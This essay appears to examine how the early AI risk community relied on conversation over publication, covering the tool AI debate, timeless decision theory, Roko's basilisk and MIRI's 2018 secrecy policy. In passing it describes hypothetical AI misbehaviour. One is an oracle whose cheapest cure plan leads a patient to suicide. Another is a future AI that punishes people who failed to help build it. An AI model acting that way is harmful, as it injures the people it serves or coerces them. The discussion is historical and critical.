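Much therefore depends on whether intelligence comes from a few deep insights or many small ones. If a few are enough, one project could suddenly pull far ahead. In December 2008, near the end of the debate, Yudkowsky published a list of his positions titled *What I Think, If Not Why*. One was that the architecture of intelligence is mostly a matter of deep insights, which he noted he had not yet addressed much on the blog. So after several weeks of public argument, he had still not written out much of his support for a point central to the disagreement, and Hanson titled one of his last posts in the debate "What Core Argument?"

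### A test case: tool AI

Karnofsky's "tool AI" objection is a good test because he said exactly what he thought was missing, and Yudkowsky answered him at length the following month. Whether the objection was right is a separate question from whether a public answer to it already existed.

Karnofsky used Google Maps as his example. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. He described such software as calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data, and then explaining the result to the user. An agent does the same calculation but then carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from what comes after it, he argued, they can make an AGI that explains and doesn't act. He argued that it would have no motive to trick anyone, and that it might help so much in designing a safe agent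 that earlier work on Friendliness would become irrelevant. He was especially bothered that the institute had published practically nothing on this idea.

Yudkowsky had published a similar argument nearly four years earlier. *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) discussed an "Oracle AI", one that only answers questions. People who proposed it often told him that such an AI wouldn't need any goals. He replied that finding a good answer is itself a difficult search. The AI has to choose what information to gather, how to pick one answer from all the possible ones, and how to improve its own code. Whatever guides those choices is a powerful optimising process, whether or not anyone calls it a goal. He didn't rule out an Oracle, but he thought that getting one to answer questions the way its programmers meant, without harmful side effects, was a large Friendly AI problem in its own right.

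Karnofsky had read this essay too. He quoted its main passage in his post as the closest thing he had seen to a public discussion of tools, but found it vague. In particular, it did not address ordinary software, which seems to do plenty of optimising without acting on its own.

Whether the 2008 essay counts as an answer depends on whether a tool is a kind of Oracle. Karnofsky said it was not, because the Oracles he had seen the institute discuss were agents with goals of their own, which people hoped to keep confined, and his tool had no goals. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012), Yudkowsky described the tool as a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle", which makes it a kind of Oracle. On that reading, he had answered a good part of the objection in 2008. But he didn't cite the 2008 essay in his reply, and instead explained why the institute had not discussed Karnofsky's suggestion.

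#### Yudkowsky's four points

Yudkowsky first answered the claim that tool AI would make the institute's work useless. He thought building a safe tool would need nearly the same people and skills as building a safe agent, because both have to model the world and work out what their users want. He compared the opposing view to thinking that someone who optimises sales for an orange company couldn't do it for a banana company.

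Yudkowsky then argued that tools have hidden dangers. Karnofsky had sketched his tool in code for Jaan Tallinn, as a program that checked every possible action and reported the best. No real planner can do this for hard problems, and even route-finding software takes shortcuts. The plan an AGI finds will therefore depend on its shortcuts as well as on the measure it maximises. People may also be unable to check the plan, and asking for one they can understand creates new problems. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI reports that the patient will almost certainly die soon, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost.

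His third point bears most directly on whether the institute had neglected its critics. Many people had an obvious solution to the problem of dangerous AI, he wrote, and the solutions were all different. Ray Kurzweil wanted to merge humans with AIs, Jürgen Schmidhuber wanted AIs that value a certain kind of complexity, and Goertzel and others had their own proposals. The leading AI textbook gave AI risk three and a half pages and didn't mention tools as an obvious answer. Nobody can reply in advance to every proposal, so the institute was not negligent in having no reply to this one.

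Finally, he argued that judging between such designs takes full-time specialists, much as pricing financial options does.

The point about answering everyone in advance is fair as a general rule but weaker in this case. Karnofsky replied in the comments that nobody should expect the institute to address every possible critique, only the stronger ones. Yudkowsky had opened his 2008 essay by saying that someone proposes an Oracle "every now and then", and he described how the standard conversation goes. One reader pointed out that Andrew Ng and Jeff Hawkins, two well-known AI figures, considered tool AI the most likely approach. Muehlhauser had already conceded, in a comment on Karnofsky's draft, that tool AI was among the objections that still lacked a clear written answer.

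#### What had still not been written

In the comments, Karnofsky tried to make the disagreement more precise using AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent by the AI researcher Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every program that could be producing what it observes, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Karnofsky proposed a version that would compute the best plan, print it and answer questions about it. People would adjust the program until the plan looked safe, and only then carry out the plan by other means.

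Yudkowsky replied that AIXI cannot represent the kind of goal Karnofsky needed. Its programs predict what the machine will sense next, and nobody knows what their inner workings refer to. Programmers can therefore give AIXI the goal of maximising something about its own sense data, but not a goal about the outside world. He called this an unsolved problem even for a toy universe with a very simple goal.

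This objection is much sharper than anything in the 2008 essay. Yudkowsky said he had listed the problem in a talk and intended to cover it in a future series of posts. Other parts of his thinking on the subject had also gone unwritten. In 2008 he told a commenter that Bostrom thought the Oracle idea might be important, so "every year or so" he reconsidered how much safety it would provide. In the 2012 reply he said he had thought a lot about what exactly people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion, but hadn't made much progress in stating it precisely.

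The exchange did not settle who was right about tools. Karnofsky concluded that he and Yudkowsky had different intuitions about a technology whose details were mostly unknown, and he saw no clear way to resolve this. Each has since been partly right. The first widely used language models mainly answered questions, much as Karnofsky expected. Companies then turned them into agents, which fits Yudkowsky's argument that most software acts without asking because human advice costs too much or adds too little. Whoever was right, the public record in May 2012 contained a partial answer. Karnofsky had found it and considered it inadequate, and the institute's director agreed that there was no clear answer.

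### Why public writing was hard to use

*Dreams of Friendliness* also shows how a public text can be of little use to an outsider. It continues the previous day's post, so its numbered list of problems starts at four. The title doesn't mention Oracles or tools. When Karnofsky asked for the institute's position, people referred him to a paper by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that was still in press. For the dangers of Oracles, that paper cited another one, also in press, and Karnofsky found that it simply assumed an Oracle would be an agent.

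Length was also a problem. A reader posted a summary in short bullet points under Yudkowsky's reply, and Yudkowsky approved of it. Someone then asked him whether he had written ten times too much.

The argument was also hard for academics to find, because they tend to look for journal papers and book chapters, and the institute had few of them. *Three new papers on AI risk* (2012) reports that its research fellows and associates published five peer-reviewed pieces between 2000 and 2011 and already had eight for 2012. Much of the argument was public, as the defenders say, but a newcomer had to know which posts to read and in what order.

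### Was reluctance to speak the real obstacle?

Ten years later, Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued that the core problem was people's nervousness about saying what they privately thought, rather than a lack of write-ups. His June 2022 post, *The inordinately slow spread of good AGI conversations in ML* (Bensinger, 2022), responded to a remark on Twitter that nobody had laid out the case for AI risk very clearly. Bensinger thought there was by then a "giant, almost overwhelming pile" of introductions, any one of which was more than sufficient, though he accepted that someone could write a much better one. Machine learning researchers who came to take AGI seriously rarely told their colleagues, he wrote, because the subject sounded weird and the colleagues might hear an attack on their field.

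One reader had worked in the AI lab of a large technology company, where bringing up AGI safety even over lunch was a faux pas. This reader thought good arguments would not help much, because most engineers take their moral priorities from the people around them. Another didn't find the existing arguments very strong, and suspected that effective altruist circles widely accepted them because the people who wanted to discuss them already believed them.

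Reluctance and poor documentation can also make each other worse. Someone nervous about raising a strange subject at work would find it easier to pass on a short, respectable paper than to defend the whole idea in conversation.

Bensinger's explanation may well be right about machine learning researchers in 2022, but it doesn't account for Goertzel and Karnofsky, who discussed the subject openly and at great length. His own reading list also weakens his claim as a defence of the earlier period. He recommended nearly fifty introductions to AI risk, but only three, none of them among his favourites, date from before 2013: Omohundro's paper, Yudkowsky's Oxford chapter and a short 2011 paper, also by Yudkowsky.

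## The view that a new field has to think in conversation

Defenders of the early AI risk community's reliance on talk can accept most of Goertzel and Karnofsky's complaints, but would say that the two men asked for a careful paper too early. In 2005 nobody had settled what "hard takeoff" or "Friendly" meant, and a writer who spent three months stating the argument in those terms might have had to start again when the terms changed. Conversation is easier to revise. A listener can interrupt at the first step that makes no sense, and the speaker can convey how seriously to take each idea, which is easily lost in writing.

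The best evidence for this view comes from close studies of how specialists in laboratories and mathematics departments pass on what they know.

### What written instructions leave out

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. In *The Tacit Dimension*, he started from "the fact that we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples, according to the reference publisher EBSCO, was that people can spot a loved one's face in a crowd almost at once without being able to explain how. He thought science depends on such knowledge, including traditions and prejudgements that researchers inherit from each other.

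In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied how physics laboratories learned to build a new laser. In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, and other laboratories tried to build their own. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed people at all of them. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or exchanged staff with it. Two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser failed.

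Often the builders didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that the machining had to be very precise, and couldn't manage it. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both worked. Collins thought collaboration could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. When a journal finally printed detailed instructions, down to the manufacturers' part numbers, an American group that decided to follow them first phoned the authors to check that the tolerances were correct.

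A later case shows how much trust can depend on personal contact. For about twenty years a group in Moscow had reported that sapphire crystals lose their vibrations extremely slowly. They claimed values of up to 400 million for the quality factor, or Q, which measures this, while nobody elsewhere had got above about 50 million. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, followed a Glasgow group that exchanged visits with Moscow in 1998. Neither visit produced a high reading, but a few days of watching the Russians work convinced the Glasgow physicists that the claim was true. In June 1999, with a Russian colleague back in their laboratory, they measured a Q above 100 million. They had learned to keep making tiny adjustments for days, and to grease the thread that held the crystal by running it behind an ear, though nobody could say exactly how much grease was right.

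These studies provide good support for the claim that a text can unintentionally leave out something essential. They also suggest that talk mostly benefits people who already have connections. Of the twelve transfers of knowledge that Collins traced between laser laboratories, eleven built on some earlier contact or acquaintance, including one that came about because a scientist had been best man at a wedding. The twelfth began with a letter from a stranger. Some omissions were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always proves its authors succeeded but never gives enough detail for others to copy them. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing.

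### Invisible colleges

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price used the term "invisible college" in 1963 for groups of scientists who keep in touch directly because there is too much literature to follow. The sociologist Diana Crane looked for such groups by asking scientists whom they talked to and worked with, and by tracing who cited whom. She found that specialists tend to form loose circles whose members interact more with each other than with outsiders. The people on the Extropians list and those who talked over lunch and at whiteboards at FHI fit this description well enough.

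Collins doubted that such surveys could show how ideas travel, since people can report only the influences they noticed. He repeated a physicist's remark that within six months of hearing an idea, many people forget who suggested it. This makes it hard to trace where a belief came from, especially if it spread through conversation, which leaves no record to check.

In the 1960s the US National Institutes of Health ran something close to an invisible college by post. *The prehistory of biology preprints* (Cobb, 2017) describes its Information Exchange Groups, which copied any paper or comment a member sent in and mailed it to the rest of the group. The first group began in 1961 with 32 members. By the end of 1965 the scheme had 3,663 members in 46 countries and had sent out 2,561 memos. Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, at first refused to join because he thought there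 was already "far too much careless and rapid communication" in his field, though he had spent years circulating his own informal papers in a small club. He later used the scheme to send out an important hypothesis about the genetic code.

The scheme was very popular with its members, and 94% of those who answered surveys said that a memo had helped them make a research decision. But Cobb found no evidence that it led to more debate, which had been one of its main aims. The scheme ended in 1967, after journals refused to print papers that had gone through it, and it left no archive or even a list of the memos. Historians can still follow much of the science because most of the important memos later appeared in journals.

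Biologists exchanged drafts alongside a large published literature, so a newcomer who had never seen a memo could still learn the field a few months late. In the AI risk community, the Singularity Institute had very few peer-reviewed papers, and much of what its staff discussed existed only in informal form.

### Thurston's two fields

*On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), by the mathematician William Thurston, is probably the best defence of thinking in conversation. Thurston compared how long it takes to pass on a proof in different ways. One specialist can often explain a new result to another in minutes, while a talk to specialists takes an hour, and the paper runs to 15 or 20 pages that the same people need hours or days to understand. He thought the difference came from gestures, drawings and questions, which let two people concentrate on whatever is causing trouble. On paper,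 the writer has to translate an idea into symbols and the reader has to translate it back.

He also said that mathematicians rely on many results that may have no written source. As a graduate student he was highly suspicious of this, but when he asked, people could give him an explanation or a proof, or send him to someone who could.

Thurston drew two contrasting cases from his own career. The first was foliations, a topic in geometry, where he quickly proved several dramatic theorems and published the most important in respectable papers. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the field because he was "cleaning it out", and graduate students stopped studying it. Thurston thought interesting questions remained, but his papers assumed background that few readers shared, and people saw little credit left for themselves while he kept proving the big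 theorems.

He changed his approach when he moved to three-dimensional spaces. He had proved a major theorem about a large class of them, but he put most of his effort into teaching the way of thinking behind it and was slow to publish proofs. Every couple of months he mailed out notes from his graduate course, eventually to about 1,200 people. Seminars around the world worked through the notes, and other mathematicians found their own proofs. The field was thriving when he wrote the essay.

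Thurston's second approach involved an enormous amount of writing, so it isn't an argument for talking instead of writing. The notes were informal and available to anyone who asked. He thought keeping the discovery to himself would have been one of the two worst things he could have done, and he regretted not publishing more. Even people who loved the notes told him they had spent three weeks of a seminar working out the details of one section.

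Thurston was also defending himself. The mathematicians Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had used his work as an example in an article criticising speculative mathematics, and *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote his essay often forget this. It adds that he never fully published the proof, although Thurston maintained that published work by himself and others documented the theorem. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn praised his essay but said it steered away from honestly labelling what an author has proved and from getting proofs into the written record. They suspected that his account fitted other sciences better than mathematics, because other sciences have weaker tools for establishing what is reliable. If so, a field like AI strategy, with weaker tools still, would depend even more on its members' judgement and have fewer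 ways to catch their mistakes.

### What undigested ideas cost later readers

In *Research Debt* (2017), the AI researcher Chris Olah and the designer Shan Carter gave that name to the burden created by leaving ideas hard to understand. They compared it to the debt programmers build up when they write code quickly and leave the mess for later. If the person who had an idea doesn't do the work of making it understandable, each reader has to, so the total work grows with the number of readers.

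Suppose someone can explain an idea through a conversation, a rough note, or a careful paper. The conversation takes two hours of the explainer's time and two of the listener's. The note takes five hours to write and ten to understand, and the paper takes sixty hours to write and three to understand.

| People who need the idea | Conversations, total hours | Rough note, total hours | Careful paper, total hours |
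|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 55 | 75 |
| 50 | 200 | 505 | 210 |
| 500 | 2,000 | 5,005 | 1,560 |

With five people, talking takes by far the least time overall, and a careful paper would waste everyone's time, especially if the idea changes next month and the author has to write it again. The paper becomes faster than conversation at 60 people. By 500, the explainer would have to spend 1,000 hours talking. The rough note takes up the most of the group's time at that size, but its author still spends only five hours on it, so the person who could fix the problem has little reason to notice it. The table also leaves out people who can't get a conversation. They either spend no time and don't learn the idea, or spend their own time trying to reconstruct it, as Goertzel did.

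Olah and Carter agree with the defenders of conversation about young ideas, for which they call a period of debt "extremely natural", but they complain that researchers often stop there. They also note that some people hold a much more developed version of an idea than the one they have made public. But they think that people who can't explain an idea well often don't understand it as well as they could. This counts against putting off writing until an idea is ready, because trying to write it may show that it isn't.

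### A test case: timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory is a useful case because he talked about it before he published it, and the discussion that followed is still online. A decision theory is a rule for choosing between actions. Such rules matter for Friendly AI because an AI that can rewrite its own code might replace a rule that keeps giving it bad results, and its designers want to know which rule it would adopt instead.

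The standard puzzle is Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor sets out two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Under causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by what it will cause, the right choice is to take both boxes because the money is already in place, but people who follow the theory usually leave with $1,000.

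Yudkowsky's answer starts with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both computing 123 × 456. Anyone who sees 56,088 on the first knows what the second shows, although neither affects the other, because both displays depend on the same arithmetic. A good predictor is similarly related to the person choosing, since it has in effect worked out the same decision. Yudkowsky concludes that the person should choose as if they were settling the result of that calculation everywhere it occurs, including inside the predictor, and so should take one box.

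#### Guessing at the theory

He later said that he had already used the theory as "hidden background" in essays on free will. In the summer of 2009 he told LessWrong readers that writing it up would take a long series of posts and wasn't his top priority. He also asked them for help with problems the theory couldn't solve. One reader compared this to Einstein asking for help with the temperature of black holes before publishing general relativity.

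That August, there seemed to be "little hope" that Yudkowsky would publish soon, so Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, combined ideas from the forum with some of his own into what became updateless decision theory. In one kind of case it deals with, someone tosses a fair coin and asks you for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they give you $10,000, provided they predicted that you would have paid on heads. Once you have seen heads, paying just loses $100, but before the toss a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. Dai's AI pays because it chooses the best response to each possible input in advance. Yudkowsky had no general theory that gave this answer.

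A commenter under Dai's post asked what people thought they were talking about when they mentioned timeless decision theory, since the material was unpublished. Dai complained to Yudkowsky that one more detail, that the theory was mainly about uncertainty over the results of calculations, "would have saved people a lot of time trying to guess". Yudkowsky (2009) quoted this complaint at the top of *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, the sketch he posted on 19 August.

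#### What readers did with the sketch

Within two days of the sketch, Gary Drescher, whose book had discussed similar puzzles, had proposed a rival theory in a comment, and Yudkowsky had answered him in a separate post, *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*. Dai found what he considered a counterexample. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Dai imagined a contest in which you submit an AI to play against AIs that run Yudkowsky's theory. Those AIs know that each of them is equally likely to face another of their kind or yours. If both players cooperate, each gets 5. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets 0.

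Suppose you submit an AI that always defects. An opponent that cooperates gets 5 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 2.5. If it defects, the others of its kind will reason the same way and defect too, so it gets 1. It therefore cooperates, and your AI gets 6. An AI that ran Yudkowsky's theory would have got 5. So a follower of the theory would choose not to build an AI that follows it, although Yudkowsky had presented the theory as one that an agent would not want to replace. He replied that his claim didn't cover this kind of problem, but called the example "an interesting dilemma" and connected it to a question he hadn't solved.

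The Singularity Institute published Yudkowsky's long write-up of the theory, *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), but it didn't win over philosophers. Years later, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares submitted a paper on the theory's successor, functional decision theory, to a philosophy journal. Wolfgang Schwarz, one of the referees, writes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper because it had already been through one round of review and still had serious problems. Schwarz thought the theory was wrong as well as badly presented.

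#### What the delay cost

The clearest loss was the time Dai and others spent guessing. They also couldn't look for mistakes in a theory they hadn't seen. One reader thought even the sketch was too thin for this, and that a scientific description should be detailed enough for a reader to find any flaw. Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't finished formalising parts of the theory, and that putting Greek letters on them would only have hidden the work left to do. This is a fair defence of an informal version, but not of the delay in publishing one.

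The delay may also have done some good. Dai gave it as his reason for building his own theory, which handled a problem that Yudkowsky's didn't. Nobody can know whether he would have found it if he'd had a finished text to read. MIRI's 2014 research guide still linked to his post.

This case supports the conversation view fairly well. A small group of capable people improved on Yudkowsky's unfinished idea through informal exchange, and a longer text followed. But Yudkowsky could have posted a sketch of a few pages earlier. He had thought the theory needed "a mini-book" and doubted that writing one was the best use of his time, yet such a sketch was enough to start the exchange.

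### Where the comparison with laboratory skill breaks down

Collins believed that all knowledge is partly tacit, even algebra, and he admitted that a new laser was an unusually good example of this. Still, learning to grease a thread is different from learning why someone expects a hard takeoff. The claim that a hard takeoff is fairly likely takes one sentence to state, and so do most reasons for believing it. Someone who believes it may also have a feel for the subject that they can't fully explain, but they can state how confident they are and what would change their mind.

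Collins later divided tacit knowledge into five kinds, most of which apply poorly to an argument like this. One is knowledge that people conceal, which raises the separate question of deliberate secrecy. Three others may shape a strategist's judgement but aren't premises: things that someone has to point at, habits whose importance nobody has recognised, and abilities, such as speaking a native language, that people use without knowing how.

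The remaining kind carries over very well. Collins called it "mismatched salience", where the expert doesn't realise what the learner needs to hear and the learner doesn't know what to ask. Karnofsky and Tallinn had this trouble when they took a month to agree on whether an imagined AI counted as a full AGI, but they resolved it in writing. A slow exchange of emails can correct a misunderstanding, and it leaves a record for later readers.

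The laser builders and the Glasgow physicists could also test their judgement by experiment. Builders could see whether a laser worked. When the first piece of Russian sapphire gave poor readings, the Russian physicist checked his notebooks and said this piece wasn't as good as he had thought. The Glasgow group kept trusting him, and later measurements showed they were right to. People in the AI risk community trusted each other's judgement in much the same way, but in 2010 no experiment could show whether a self-improving AI would escape control, so they had more need of arguments that a sceptic could check.

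Thurston could get a proof of an unwritten theorem by asking for one, but Goertzel asked for the full argument behind the Scary Idea and didn't get it. Unsettled ideas justify the institute's lack of a polished paper in 2001, but they are a poor reason for a critic to have still been waiting in 2012 for a list of premises with the case for each.

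## The case for withholding research and strategy on purpose

Some of the delay in publishing timeless decision theory may have been deliberate. Anna Salamon, by then on MIRI's board, said that the group had tried "paranoidly" to make sure a later result, logical induction, wasn't dangerous before releasing it, and had done something similar with timeless decision theory. Logical induction is a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Salamon pointed out that it involved no practical engineering. Nate Soares (2018), who ran MIRI, quoted her in *2018 Update* while explaining why the organization would stop publishing most of its results.

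Anyone who defends deliberately withholding research and strategy has to show that publishing some true ideas does more harm than good, and that the people withholding them can tell roughly which ideas those are.

### How a true idea can do harm

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. Bostrom introduced the term in *Information Hazards* (2011) and listed dozens of kinds. Some involve detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal germ, but a general idea can also be dangerous. Once capable engineers know that nuclear fission could power a bomb, they can work out the details themselves. Bostrom added that repeating public information can also be risky if it draws attention to an especially effective way of doing damage.

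Safety research on AI may be prone to this problem, because understanding how to control a thinking machine overlaps with understanding how to build one. The argument for secrecy goes roughly like this:

1. Some discoveries in safety research would also help people build more powerful AI.
2. If AI becomes very powerful before anyone can control it, the result could be a catastrophe.
3. It may take years to find out which discoveries would have this effect.
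4. An organisation can publish later what it holds back now, but it can't take back what it has published.
5. Researchers who must decide whether an idea is safe before they mention it will avoid whole areas, possibly including the best ones.
6. So they should talk freely among themselves and release results only when they have a good reason to.

Because a published result cannot be taken back, even a small chance of serious harm can justify delaying publication. Suppose a result has a 5% chance of helping dangerous work, and another year of study would show whether it does. If it is harmless, the delay sets safety researchers elsewhere back by one unit of progress. Waiting therefore loses 0.95 units on average, while publishing at once causes, on average, 5% of the harm a dangerous result would do. Waiting is better if that harm is more than 19 times as bad as the delay, a condition easily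 met when the harm might be human extinction.

But this assumes that the year of study gives an answer. If it doesn't, the organisation is in the same position twelve months later, and by the same calculation it should wait again. It also assumes that nobody else makes the discovery in the meantime.

Some evidence from central banking supports the claim that people think more freely in private. Bostrom cites a study of the committee that sets US interest rates, which found that publishing detailed transcripts stifled dissent and seemed to make the debate worse. Central bankers presumably fear embarrassment more than catastrophe, but either fear can stop people from sharing half-formed ideas.

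Bostrom thought the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it, because ignorance can be more dangerous than knowledge. He did not conclude that people should keep more secrets. He wrote that outsiders often have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy, and that "Secrecy breeds corruption." He also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, since people infer that anything worth hiding must be valuable.

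### The deletion of Roko's post

LessWrong had already provided an example in July 2010, when a member called Roko published a post that drew on timeless decision theory and on Yudkowsky's proposal that a Friendly AI should aim at what humanity would want if people knew more. Such an AI might wish that people had built it sooner, since it could have saved more lives. Roko suggested that it might punish people who had known about existential risks but hadn't given all their spare money to reducing them.

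The AI couldn't change what those people had already done. But they might have given more if they had foreseen the punishment, much as the predictor in Newcomb's problem fills a box based on the choice it predicts. By this reasoning, the threat applied only to people who had thought about it, including anyone who read the post.

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject from LessWrong for about five years. The idea spread anyway as "Roko's basilisk", named after the mythical reptile that kills with a look. Most people heard that an evil AI would torture everyone who didn't help build it, and that LessWrong's members, above all Yudkowsky, believed this and were terrified. In a 2014 Slate article, David Auerbach introduced the AI as somewhat malevolent. In Roko's post it was the benevolent AI that the Singularity Institute hoped to build, so the idea was partly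 a worry about the institute's own plans.

Yudkowsky explained on Reddit in 2014 that he had never thought Roko's argument was correct. He was shocked that someone who believed he had found an idea that would harm its readers would immediately post it in public. He also thought the argument resembled other ideas that might be harmful, and that nobody stood to gain from knowing any of them. He called his reaction foolish.

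This is plausible, but outsiders had some excuse for misreading him. In 2010 he had told Roko that only thinking about such blackmail in enough detail could give a superintelligence a motive to go through with it, which sounds as if he took the danger seriously. The ban also kept the best objections off the site where people were most able to make them. One objection was that an AI gains nothing by threatening people who would ignore the threat, so a sensible person can resolve to ignore it. Newcomers who met the idea elsewhere often heard about the threat but not the objections to it.

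### Which kinds of openness help

An AI developer can be open about some things and closed about others. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom tried to work out what developers should share. His main worry was that openness would make the race to build advanced AI closer, because it is hard to get far ahead when everyone has the same algorithms. Suppose the leading team has a working AI and needs six more months to build and test its controls. It can stop to do that work if it is a year ahead, but if it is only a month ahead, stopping would let a less careful competitor finish first.

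Bostrom also found many benefits in openness. It spreads useful software cheaply, and it helps with recruitment because researchers like to publish. It makes a small group less likely to keep the gains from AI for itself, and openness about capabilities gives everyone else more warning of what is coming. If developers commit to sharing, their rivals have less reason to rush. Outsiders can also check whether a system is safe. Bostrom thought they might help more with safety than with capabilities, because people can more easily fool themselves about an AI's safety than about its abilities, which they can test.

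His tentative conclusions about long-term risk differ according to what is being shared:

| What a developer shares | Main effects | Bostrom's view |
|---|---|---|
| Science, algorithms and source code | Closer race, less room to pause, less chance of a monopoly | Probably raises the risk, but costs less in the early years |
| Safety techniques | Others can use them and find mistakes | Good, if they don't reveal too much else |
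| Capabilities and forecasts | Society can prepare, but rivals may speed up | Mixed |
| Goals, plans and governance | More trust between rivals | Generally good |

A developer could start out open and become closed later, as OpenAI did. But Bostrom pointed out that rivals can't treat openness as a promise to share the benefits if the developer can reverse it.

MIRI's research could belong in two rows. It was work on safety, which Bostrom wanted people to share, but Soares feared it might also turn out to be science that brings powerful AI closer.

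### MIRI's 2018 policy

MIRI announced in November 2018 that most of its results would "remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". It would usually release a result only if it expected a specific benefit to safety from doing so. Previously, MIRI staff had needed a reason to withhold a result rather than to publish it.

The policy covered most of MIRI's work, especially a set of projects begun in 2017. Modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network to reduce its errors. The result is very hard for people to understand. MIRI wanted a different foundation, designed from the start so that people could see what the system was doing and direct it. Soares described these aims and said staff wrote much of the code in the programming language Haskell, but he gave no technical details.

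#### The reasons

Soares called MIRI's work "deconfusion", by which he meant learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He argued that it is hard to predict where such insights lead, and gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, to show how large the error could be. It makes calculations safer but no faster, and publishing something like it could only help. Probability theory can't sort pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to discovering the machine learning methods that can. If MIRI's ideas were more like probability theory, publishing them might speed up dangerous work many years later.

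He said that this worry already made researchers flinch away from new ideas. They reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nobody would share the discussion. The new policy would let them talk to colleagues first and decide about safety before publishing, instead of worrying about it before they spoke.

The rest of his case was mostly about time. MIRI was in a hurry, other groups were doing plenty of outreach, and writing for a wide audience took attention away from research. He also thought that outsiders would get little from half-formed ideas. The physicist Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes on electricity and magnetism, and most scientists could wait until James Clerk Maxwell had reduced them to a few equations. MIRI would know more later about what to release, and could share a result with everyone or only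 with other careful groups.

These reasons about time repeat the argument for thinking in conversation, and they don't require secrecy. An organisation that only wants to save time can post its rough notes and refuse to explain them. Donald Hobson suggested nearly this in the LessWrong comments on Bensinger (2018), *On MIRI's new research directions*. Hobson wanted MIRI to post rough scraps once it was confident they were safe, because keen students would read them anyway and arrive better prepared. Soares's best answer is that people think differently when they expect strangers to read their notes. But that justifies secrecy as an aid to concentration, which is a more modest reason than preventing a catastrophe.

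The concern that publishing could speed up AI also depends on how soon AGI will arrive. Soares accepted that if ordinary deep learning was already close to AGI, MIRI's theories would have little time to influence capabilities work, so publishing them would carry less risk. But people at MIRI disagreed about how likely this was, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if AGI was near.

#### The costs MIRI expected

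Soares listed the drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, to get useful criticism, and to raise money from donors who couldn't see the work. Researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without its ideas, and keeping the work private would take effort and lose MIRI some goodwill. He planned to offset some of the damage to recruitment and wasn't very worried about slowing others down, but he expected MIRI to bear most of the other drawbacks in full. In return, he predicted "a significant net speed-up to our research progress".

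Readers on LessWrong were fairly sympathetic. Ben Pace thought the policy was very bad for building a research field but sensible for an organisation that only wanted to make progress. David Manheim said that people working on biosecurity had a similar problem, since publicly discussing how to prevent an attack can give attackers ideas. A doctoral student working on related questions expected to be frustrated if he rediscovered what MIRI already knew, but he understood the decision.

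### Judging work that nobody could see

Staff were supposed to judge the private research partly by practical checks, such as whether a program passed the compiler's tests or whether someone had a proof. Otherwise, Soares wrote, they had to recognise progress mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. He said, without giving a list, that many people at MIRI had long-term ideas about which small achievements would show the work was on course.

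Donors saw even less. In the fundraising appeal that followed, MIRI (2018) gave a budget of about $4.8 million for the coming year, a goal of hiring ten researchers over two years, and links to recent public results, which it described as relatively small. Most of these came from Agent Foundations, its older mathematical research on how an AI should reason about a world it is part of. Donors could check whether MIRI hired and spent as planned, but not whether its main research was any good.

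MIRI had previously offered a better test. Scott Garrabrant, who led its Agent Foundations work, predicted how much progress that work would make in 2018 in each of five areas, then scored the published results. According to MIRI's review of 2018, they fell short of his predictions in three areas and matched them in two. But MIRI had kept more of its research private than Garrabrant had expected, so it warned readers not to treat the scores as a measure of its overall progress. It then stopped making such predictions because it couldn't easily guess what it would disclose.

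At least one reviewer withdrew support from MIRI because it withheld research. Larks, a pseudonymous donor who publishes a yearly comparison of AI safety charities, had given to MIRI for many years and admired its work, but wrote in December 2018 that the lack of disclosure made it impossible to give again in good faith. Donors often back researchers whose work they can't judge, and MIRI's earlier public results were a reasonable basis for a first gift, but that basis gets weaker each year that new results stay hidden.

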